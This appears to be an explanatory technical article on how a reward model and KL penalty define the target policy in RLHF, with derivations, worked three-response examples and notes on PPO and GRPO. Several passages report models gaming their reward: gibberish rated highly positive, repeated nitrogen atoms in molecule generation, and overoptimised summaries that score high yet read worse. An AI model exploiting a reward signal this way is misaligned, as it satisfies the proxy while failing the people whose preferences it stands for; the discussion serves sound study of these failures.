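# How a reward model defines and regularises the policy of a fine-tuned language model

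## Policies, reward models and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training so that people like its answers better. People compare different answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. The language model is then trained to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty, or regulariser, for moving away from the version it started as.

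The reward model's scores and the KL penalty together determine one best distribution over answers. Researchers have not settled on a meaning for "reward-model-based regularisation". Here it refers to this arrangement, in which a reward model's finite scores fix how far each answer's probability may move.

### A language model as a policy

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In its first round of training, as Korbak (2024) explains in the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x follows by multiplication:

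π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so the model is a distribution over responses as well as a predictor of tokens. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so their probabilities are tiny. This is one reason the formulas in this field use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

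In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) apply the term to a language model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Training algorithms often count each token as a separate action instead. Whole responses are simpler to use when working out what policy training should produce, because the reward model scores only finished responses.

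The reference policy, π_ref, is the model that fine-tuning starts from or stays close to. It need not be a raw pretrained model. For their story-continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues took GPT-2, trained it further on books and made its sampling less random. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used a model that had already learned to summarise Reddit posts.

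### Scores from comparisons

Asking people to score responses directly works badly. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and that their ratings drifted as the model's output changed. Choosing the best of several responses is easier, so labellers do that instead, and the reward model has to infer scores from their choices.

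The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the gap:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A reward gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives a 73% preference and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took their summarising model and added an output layer that produces a single number. They then trained it to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)) over the human judgments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four responses, and modelled the probability of each pick as e^r for that response divided by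 the sum of e^r over all four. With two responses, this formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because the formula uses nothing else. Scores of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 101. The added constant can also differ between prompts without affecting any comparison, so a score of 4 on one prompt doesn't show that the response is better than one that scores 2 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition for a fixed set of items: the data determine the scores, up to one added constant, if the comparisons connect all the items. If labellers compare poems only with poems, the data don't determine how the scores of poems relate to those of anything else. In RLHF almost every prompt and response is unique, so the connections come from how the network generalises across similar examples.

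Doubling the scores turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and changes the predicted preference from 73% to 88%, so the comparisons do fix a scale. That scale depends partly on how much the labellers disagree. On four-way choices, Ziegler and his co-authors picked the same response as each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for random picking. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a split vote implies a small gap in quality, although some votes split because people want different things.

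### What happens when reward is the only goal

The obvious way to use a reward model is to maximise the expected score E[r], the average of r(x, y) over responses weighted by π(y|x). This average can't exceed the highest score, and it equals the highest score only when all the probability is on responses with that score. If two responses score 2.0 and 2.1, moving probability from the first to the second always raises the average, so the first has zero probability at the maximum. A larger gap between the scores would increase the gain from each move but wouldn't change the optimal policy.

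Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. The best policy puts probability one on the top-scoring response, or spreads it over the top scorers if several tie. They distinguish collapse from poor exploration and from a flawed reward model, which resemble it in practice. Better exploration would not help, because the optimum itself is degenerate. A better reward model would not help either, because even if r captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal policy would always give the same answer to the same prompt.

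Korbak and colleagues concede that for translation or summarisation one may want only the single best output. But they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a language model's most probable output is often poor. The second argument seems weaker than the first here, because a perfect reward would select the best output, not the most probable one. Collapse to a single output is clearly a loss for a model that writes stories, or one whose users draw several samples and choose among them.

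Fluency and variety can fall even though training runs stop before they reach the optimum. Korbak and colleagues list reports of this from translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses training on planning tasks and similarly concludes that, without a penalty, the variety of the model's outputs keeps shrinking as training goes on.

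### KL divergence in both directions

Holding the policy near the reference requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of their probabilities. It has two versions, which differ in the distribution that does the averaging:

Reverse: KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Forward: KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · log[π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)]

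Both are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, and a reference policy that gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, which make the unit a "nat", the divergences for several trained policies are:

| Trained policy (A, B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
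| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 1, 0 | 0.11 | infinite |
| 0, 1 | 2.30 | infinite |

The reverse KL penalty is only 0.11 for a policy that never produces B, but 2.30 for one that always produces B, which the reference rarely produces. The forward KL penalty is infinite if the policy gives either option zero probability. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this property to show that, with a forward penalty, the best probability of a correct answer always lies strictly between 0 and 1.

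*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the usual terms for the two directions of KL. It calls forward KL "mode-covering", because it penalises a policy for neglecting any output the reference produces. It calls reverse KL more "mode-seeking", because it penalises output that the reference finds unlikely but puts little penalty on omissions. Reverse KL gave better results in the paper's tests on mathematical reasoning. The paper suggests this is probably because forward KL kept the output more random than the task required. The tests used one small model, so they provide little evidence about other tasks.

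RLHF normally uses reverse KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) writes it as an average over the trained policy's own responses. Reinforcement learning already generates these, which makes reverse KL convenient in practice.

### The penalised objective

Putting the pieces together, fine-tuning looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The penalty strength β is the price in reward of one nat of divergence. For a single response the same quantity is r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], so a response pays more the further its probability has risen above its reference value.

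In the two-response example, suppose A scores 0, B scores 1 and β = 0.5. The reward minus the KL penalty is then 0.1 for the reference policy, 1 − 0.5 × 2.30 (about −0.15) for always answering B, and 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.51 (about 0.24) for an even split. The even split is the best of these three, but with β = 0, always answering B would be best. The exact best policy is found by multiplying each response's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling the results to add up to one. A forward KL penalty, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) discusses alongside the reverse one used here, leads to a different optimum.

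The unknown constant left over from Bradley-Terry training doesn't change which policy is best, because adding 100 to every score for a prompt adds 100 to J for every policy. The scale of the scores does matter, since doubling them has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted their scores, so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a variance of 1 on the reference policy's output. The KL penalty at a β of 0.1 can therefore have quite different strengths, relative to the scores, in different papers.

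The divergence is often more informative than β. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues varied β during training to reach a chosen divergence, which was 10 nats for cheerful story continuations of 24 tokens. An average log-ratio of 10 corresponds to a response about 22,000 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference. Spread evenly over 24 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

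### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty comes from control theory, where Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others studied agents that maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought it to the fine-tuning of pretrained sequence models. They trained a small network on 30,000 songs and then rewarded it for following rules of melody, under the objective E[r]/c − KL. Multiplying by c gives the objective above, with c in place of β. Fine-tuning cut the share of notes in excessively repeated runs from 63% to nearly zero. Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to language models and replaced the handwritten rules with a reward model trained on human choices. Stiennon and colleagues then used the same method for summarisation, with larger models and more careful labelling. Labellers preferred the summaries of their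 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

### Two purposes of one term

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps the policy's outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. Only the first of these would still be useful if the reward model were perfect.

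Rewriting the penalty makes the first purpose easier to see:

−β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

H(π) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is, and the other term favours text that is probable under the reference model. Roughly, the entropy term maintains variety and the reference term maintains fluency. Experiments have removed each in turn. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model with no penalty to produce positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier built on Amazon reviews. It produced the same string of gibberish for every prompt shown in the paper, and the classifier rated it 99.97% positive. With an entropy bonus but no reference term, the model still produced gibberish, but it was more varied. One of the methods in *Sequence Tutor* kept the reference term and dropped the entropy. Its optimal policy always plays the single best next note, so Jaques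 and colleagues had to add randomness back when they generated melodies. Listeners liked those melodies about as much as the ones from the best method with the full penalty.

A bug reported by Ziegler and colleagues shows that the KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent without correcting a faulty reward. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training still pulled the model towards natural language but now favoured text that labellers would rate low. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

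Keeping the policy close to the reference model can also hold back learning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* finds that the KL penalty does this when the starting model gives good answers very little probability, but protects variety when that model is already capable. This trade-off applies even when a reliable checker replaces the learned reward model, as in the mathematical training that *A Comedy of Estimators* studies, where there is much less need for the penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward.

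The KL penalty is a crude guard against a faulty reward model. It depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference, so it penalises a real improvement as much as an exploit that moves the probabilities equally far. When Jaques and colleagues trained a model to generate drug-like molecules, they saw that it could win reward by writing a single nitrogen atom repeatedly or a long chain of carbons. They added explicit penalties for both instead of relying on the KL term. Stiennon and colleagues varied β and had people judge the resulting summaries. A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but a great deal made them worse even as their predicted quality stayed high. This failure is known as overoptimisation.

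## How a reward model and a reference policy determine a target policy

Exactly one policy maximises the penalised objective J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), and there is a formula for it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The target policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then divides by the normaliser Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call this form a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution and treat β as a temperature. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, lists several fields that reached it independently and says that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

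### Deriving the formula

Each prompt has its own distribution over responses, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt and drop x from the notation. Written out as a sum, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · (r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)])

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with calculus. Adding a tiny amount of probability to response y changes J at the rate

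r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β

The probabilities must add up to one, so raising π(y) lowers the total probability of the other responses by the same amount. At the maximum, moving probability from one response to another can't raise J, so the rate at which J changes with π(y) must be the same for every response. Setting this rate equal to a constant and solving for the policy gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for all responses. Exponentiating both sides gives π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, because the constant factor must be 1/Z for the probabilities to add up to one.

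A piece of algebra then proves that this policy really is the best one. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the sum makes π_ref cancel:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the only maximiser, its value is β · log Z, and any other policy falls short of that value by β · KL(π‖π*), as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also shows.

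The identity expresses the shortfall as a divergence from the target π*, whereas the penalty is a divergence from the reference. Maximising penalised reward is therefore the same problem as approaching π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this holds even if a network can represent only some distributions. Among those, the one with the highest J also has the smallest KL(π‖π*).

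The proof needs Z to be finite. Capping response length guarantees this because it leaves a finite number of responses, and so does an upper limit on the scores. The formula also shows that finite scores can't make the target policy produce a response that the reference policy never produces, or reduce to zero the probability of a response that the reference policy can produce.

### An example with three responses

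Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the highest-scoring response is also the least likely. With β = 1, the exponential factors are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.6, 0.815 and 0.739, which add up to Z = 2.154. Dividing by Z gives the target policy (0.279, 0.379, 0.343).

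With β = 0.5, the factors are 1, 7.389 and 54.6, Z is 8.277, and the target policy is (0.072, 0.268, 0.660). Halving β nearly doubles the probability of C.

The identity is easy to check at β = 1, where β · log Z = 0.768:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from reference | J | KL(π‖π*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.268 |
| Target (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) | 1.064 | 0.297 | 0.768 | 0 |
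| Equal thirds | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.759 | 0.008 |
| Always C | 2.000 | 2.303 | −0.303 | 1.070 |

In every row the last two columns add up to 0.768, apart from rounding. Equal thirds is almost as good as the target. Always answering C earns the most reward but has the lowest J.

Response B's probability rises from 0.300 to 0.379 at β = 1 but falls below 0.300 at β = 0.5. The log-ratio of a response's target probability to its reference probability is r/β − log Z, so a response gains probability only if its score exceeds β · log Z. This threshold is 0.768 at β = 1 and 1.057 at β = 0.5, and B scores 1. The threshold is never below the reference policy's average score, which is 0.5 here. A response can therefore score above average and still become less likely, because probability moves to responses with higher scores.

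### Shifting and rescaling the scores

Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt does not change the target policy, because it multiplies each response's unnormalised probability and Z by exp(c/β), which cancels.

Rescaling the reward changes the target policy, because the formula contains r and β only as the ratio r/β. In the example, doubling the scores to (0, 2, 4) at β = 1 gives the same target as keeping the original scores and setting β = 0.5.

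Comparing two responses removes Z altogether:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Under the reference policy, C is one sixth as likely as A. C's score is 2 higher than A's. At β = 1, this multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e² ≈ 7.389, so C is 1.23 times as likely as A under the target policy.

### Why nobody can compute Z for real text

Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, and computing the sum exactly would require scoring each one with the reward model.

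*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) considers a special case in which the sum Z is easy to compute. Each token in the reference depends only on the one before it, and the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring pairs of tokens. The target then splits into factors for each pair. Z can be found by storing these factors in a matrix and multiplying by it repeatedly, starting from the end of the text. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of exponentially. This method doesn't apply to real language models, because they use the whole preceding text and reward models score the response as a whole.

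Z can instead be estimated by sampling, because it is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference. But a few rare responses can make up nearly all of this average. In the example at β = 0.1, C accounts for 99.99% of Z, though the reference produces it only one time in ten. Ten samples will miss C 35% of the time, and the estimate of Z will then be too low by a factor of more than 2,000. With real text, the best responses are usually much rarer than one in ten.

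Generating from the target one token at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because every partial response has its own version of the sum Z. The target's probability for the next token is its reference probability times a ratio of two averages of exp(r/β). The numerator is the average over completions that begin with that token, and the denominator is the average over all completions from the current point. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) expresses the optimal policy through "soft value functions", which are β times the logarithms of such averages. Before the first token, the value is β · log Z.

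### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, a belief about responses before any evidence about preferences. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward function, and the target policy is the posterior, the belief updated on that evidence. Z is the normalising constant.

To make this precise, they introduce an event meaning roughly "this response is optimal" and set its probability to exp(r) at β = 1. A probability can't exceed one, so no score can be above zero. Subtracting 2 from every score in the example meets this condition without changing the target. A, B and C then have probabilities of 0.135, 0.368 and 1 of being "optimal". The average of these probabilities under the reference is 0.292, so Bayes' rule gives C a posterior of 0.1 × 1/0.292 = 0.343, as before. One could also produce the target directly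 by sampling from the reference and keeping each response with its probability of being optimal, which would keep about 29% of samples.

At β = 1, the Bayesian reading fits the Bradley-Terry model well. A score gap of 2 means that labellers prefer C to A at odds of 7.389 to 1, and the target multiplies the reference odds by the same number. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is squared, as if the same evidence had been counted twice. Ordinary Bayesian updating wouldn't allow this, because the model of the evidence determines its strength, whereas in fine-tuning someone chooses β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on such choices.

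### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view mainly because it separates modelling from inference. Modelling means choosing the target distribution, and inference means producing samples from it or training a network to approximate it. A project can fail at modelling if the target doesn't describe what people want, or at inference if the trained model doesn't get close to the target.

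The exponential formula is only one way to define the target policy. For a chatbot that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues follow earlier work and multiply the reference probability of each response by 0 if it contains swear words and by 1 if it doesn't. This removes swearing completely and preserves the relative probabilities of all other responses, which the exponential formula could not do with any finite score.

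*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar separation to explain lost variety. It measures concentration by the probability that two independent samples are identical, and splits the difference between a trained model and human writers into two parts. The part between the trained model and π* comes from training, while the part between π* and the human distribution would remain even if training were perfect. Whether π* is too concentrated depends on the reward and the reference, so the paper doesn't claim that it generally is. In the three-response example, a moderate push towards the rare response (β = 1) increases variety, lowering the probability of two identical samples from 0.46 under the reference to 0.34. A stronger push (β = 0.5) raises that probability to 0.51, which is less variety than the reference had.

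Defining the target policy π* and approximating it are less independent than Korbak and colleagues suggest. If the network can represent π* exactly, minimising any sensible measure of distance from π* gives π* itself. Otherwise, the closest available policy depends on the measure, and reverse and forward KL can lead to very different compromises.

### Is reinforcement learning the wrong frame?

Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning (RL) is not an adequate framework for fine-tuning language models. They cite what they call a double dissociation, in which RL without a KL term leads to collapse, whereas minimising a KL divergence without RL works well. The two examples they give of the second case are ordinary supervised training and Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a forward KL divergence to a target and, they report, gives results comparable to penalised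 RL. They conclude that divergence minimisation, rather than reward maximisation, explains the success of RLHF.

The two descriptions of penalised RL are equivalent under the identity, so it can't be used to choose between them. The argument therefore rests on the double dissociation, which is weaker than it looks. Removing the KL term means setting β to zero, which changes the target as well as the framework. At β = 0.1, the target in the three-response example already gives C a probability of 0.9999. A method that minimises the divergence from this target will also collapse, and will do so more completely as it gets closer to the target.

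Minimising a divergence does not protect variety in general either. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses a simple model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. Even if the model has learned both behaviours perfectly and training adjusts only their proportions, minimising forward KL on examples of the new behaviour alone drives the old one's share to zero. If a fraction of the examples show the old behaviour, it keeps exactly that share. Minimising reverse KL to a target that includes both behaviours also preserves the old one. These are mathematical results about idealised distributions, but it seems likely that real policies also retain the behaviours their target contains.

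Dymetman's paper on binary rewards considers a checker that scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0. Every policy that is always correct then earns the maximum reward, whether it repeats a single correct answer or keeps all the reference policy's correct answers in their original proportions. Maximising reward alone doesn't favour either policy, so it allows collapse onto a single answer but doesn't require it.

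With a KL penalty, the ideal target favours the varied policy as β approaches zero, but a network that can't match this target may still collapse. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in an example with five responses, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and nearly preserves the reference's proportions, while the other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one response. Once β falls below about 0.064, the concentrated policy has the higher J. By the identity, it is also closer to π* in reverse KL, so calling the training divergence minimisation would not prevent the collapse.

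It is also hard to credit the KL term alone for the success of RLHF, because with a reward of zero everywhere, the target is just the reference and the model learns nothing. The division between reward and reference is partly a matter of convention. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes a case where the reward is zero and the reference is the base model's distribution raised to a power α. The target would be exactly the same if the reference were the base model and the reward were (α − 1) · β · log π_base.

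The critique is stronger against RL in the narrow sense, because maximising expected reward alone is a poor specification for a model meant to produce varied text. Distribution matching also covers more cases than RL. For example, minimising forward KL isn't equivalent to RL, because forward KL averages over the target's responses instead of the policy's own. Korbak's thesis describes RLHF as a special case of distribution matching.

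RL has long included methods with entropy or KL terms, and it overlaps with distribution matching. A 2025 paper shows that Relative Trajectory Balance, a training objective aimed at the same kind of target, is equivalent to an existing RL method called Trust-PCL. Korbak's thesis also borrows from RL to reduce the noise in distribution matching's gradient estimates. The target policy is a better guide than expected reward to what training should produce, but RL can still be used to reach it.

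### How much reward the target gains

The formula for π* also determines how much the expected reward rises. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the gain is

E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r] = β · [KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)]

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. The proof starts from the earlier expression for the score, r(y) = β · log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · log Z. Averaging it over the target's responses gives β · KL(π*‖π_ref) + β · log Z. Averaging it over the reference's responses gives −β · KL(π_ref‖π*) + β · log Z. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the log Z terms and gives the theorem.

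In the three-response example at β = 1, expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06448. This gain of 0.56448 is the sum of the reverse KL, 0.29697, and the forward KL, 0.26751. The reverse KL is the policy's penalty, and the forward KL is its net improvement in J over the reference.

### The older square-root rule

Before this theorem, researchers relied on a rule of thumb that reward grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. Korbak and colleagues cite RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues that showed this pattern throughout training. They list the pattern among the things their Bayesian account can't explain. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes the same empirical pattern for both RL and best-of-N, which means sampling N responses and keeping the highest-scoring one.

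Mroueh and Nitsure (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, showed that the gain is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence if the reference's scores are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme scores are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer. If the scores have heavier tails, the gain can be larger and can grow in direct proportion to the KL divergence.

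Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their result disproves the square-root scaling. That seems too strong. When β is large, the target is close to the reference. The gain is then approximately V/β, where V is the variance of the scores under the reference, and each of the two KL divergences is approximately V/(2β²). Combining these gives a gain of about √(2V · KL), which is the square-root rule. If the scores follow a bell curve exactly, the rule is exact for every β. In the example, V is 0.45 and the rule does reasonably well:

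| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Exact gain | √(2V · reverse KL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.268 | 0.564 | 0.517 |
| 0.5 | 1.061 | 1.113 | 1.087 | 0.977 |
| 0.1 | 2.301 | 12.698 | 1.500 | 1.439 |

The exact gain exceeds the value in the last column. This doesn't contradict Mroueh and Nitsure, because the constant in their limit can be larger than the variance. The approximation may also partly explain the pattern that puzzled Korbak and colleagues. It can't fully explain it, because the approximation describes optimal policies, and real training runs need not pass through them.

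### Estimating the gain before training

Computing the theorem's two divergences directly would require the target policy, which nobody has before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference:

Gain = Cov_π_ref(r, exp(r/β)/Z)

The second quantity is the factor by which the target policy multiplies a response's reference probability. In the example at β = 1, the factors are 0.464, 1.262 and 3.430. Under the reference policy, score times factor averages 1.064. The factors average 1, so the product of the average score and the average factor is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves 0.564 again.

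The target policy's gain in expected reward over the reference can be estimated from n responses sampled from the reference. The estimate is the average score with each response weighted by exp(r/β), minus the ordinary average. The same samples give an estimate of the reverse KL, which is the weighted average score divided by β, minus the logarithm of the estimated Z. Repeating the calculation for many values of β gives an estimated curve of the best possible reward at each distance from the reference, before any training. Such curves have been used to measure how far trained policies fell short of the optimum.

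Tests of the estimators used a one-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model that answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. The estimates usually stabilised with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, though they needed more samples at small β. With only 10 or 100 samples, they were too low. In the three-response example, if ten samples contain seven As, three Bs and no C, the estimated gain at β = 1 is 0.24 instead of 0.564 because C is missing.

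With more samples, this problem appears at a higher KL, but it doesn't go away. A KL estimate from n samples can't exceed log n, and it reaches log n only when one sample has all the weight. The curves use 10,000 samples per prompt, so the maximum estimate is 9.21 nats. The curve for the safety task ends at 9.14 nats, so its far end probably reflects the number of samples more than any limit of the model.

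## Approaching the target by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can move a model towards the target policy without computing the normaliser Z. Each update uses only responses the current policy produced, their scores, and their probabilities under the current policy and the reference.

### One training step

A training step begins by drawing responses from the current policy π. The reward model scores each response, and the training program subtracts β times the log-ratio, which gives a penalised reward:

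R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The program then subtracts a baseline b, usually an estimate of the average penalised reward for that prompt. The difference R − b is the response's advantage. Responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. On average, the parameters move in the direction

E[(R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the parameters that raises the response's log-probability fastest. This is a policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that follows it is called REINFORCE.

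R contains π, so changing the parameters also changes R, which adds a term to the gradient. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, show that this term is −β · E[∇ log π], which equals zero. Probabilities always add up to one, so the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses is zero. The same fact explains why subtracting a baseline from the score doesn't bias the update. The baseline is useful because it reduces noise. Without it, if every score were close to 100, the update would strongly push up the probability of every sampled response, and the useful information would lie in small differences between these pushes.

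### The three-response example

In the example from the previous section, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the scores are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Suppose the network has one adjustable number for each response, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The exact gradient for a response's logit is then the response's probability times its advantage, π(y) · (R(y) − J), where J is the average penalised reward.

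Training starts at the reference, so all the log-ratios are zero and the penalised rewards are just the scores. Their average is 0.5, which makes the advantages −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying by the probabilities gives −0.3 for A and 0.15 for both B and C. The table shows what happens when each update adds the full gradient to the logits:

| Updates | Policy (A, B, C) | Penalised rewards (A, B, C) | J |
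| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.489, 0.383, 0.128 | 0.205, 0.755, 1.755 | 0.614 |
| 3 | 0.380, 0.436, 0.184 | 0.456, 0.627, 1.390 | 0.702 |
| Limit | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 0.768, 0.768, 0.768 | 0.768 |

As C becomes more likely, its log-ratio grows and its penalised reward falls. A becomes less likely than it was under the reference, so its log-ratio is negative and the penalty term raises its reward. The updates stop when all three penalised rewards are equal, because every advantage is then zero. Only π* meets this condition, and each penalised reward then equals β · log Z.

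The reward model and the penalty therefore determine the stopping point together. At π*, C's raw score is still 0.936 above the average of 1.064. The penalty of 1.232 on C and the bonus of 0.768 for A together cancel the difference between their raw scores. Sampling noise also disappears at this point if the baseline is the batch's own average, since every sampled response has the same penalised reward.

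*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that, for real language models, the gradient can't be large when the penalised rewards vary little across the policy's responses. Their variance can also be low when the policy is far from the target. If the policy produces a good response once in 10,000 samples, that response adds almost nothing to the variance, so training will be slow at first however high the response scores.

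### What PPO and GRPO add

Generating responses takes a lot of computing time, so training programs often use one batch for several updates. After the first update, the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy, π_old. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Ziegler and colleagues used, corrects for this with the ratio w = π/π_old, usually computed token by token, and replaces the plain policy gradient with the gradient of

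min(w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and clip restricts w to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. PPO also trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come from each partial response. These predictions serve as the baseline.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping but has no value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes groups of 16 responses.

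That division changes the target when the penalty is a separate term, as it is in GRPO. Dividing only the rewards by their standard deviation s amounts to multiplying β by s. In the three-response example, with large groups and an exact KL gradient, training would stop at (0.192, 0.360, 0.448), as if β were 0.76 instead of 1. With pass/fail rewards, the penalty is weakest on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because s is smallest there. Later versions often drop the division; *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses only the reward minus the group's mean as the advantage.

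### Clipping and the penalty

Clipping limits how far the updates on each batch move the policy from π_old, whereas the KL penalty discourages overall drift from π_ref. If ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20% more likely than when the batch was sampled, but clipping does not make it less likely again. The next batch is sampled from the updated policy, so the token can then become another 20% more likely. After ten batches it could be 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6 times as likely as it was at the start, and clipping puts no limit on the total increase.

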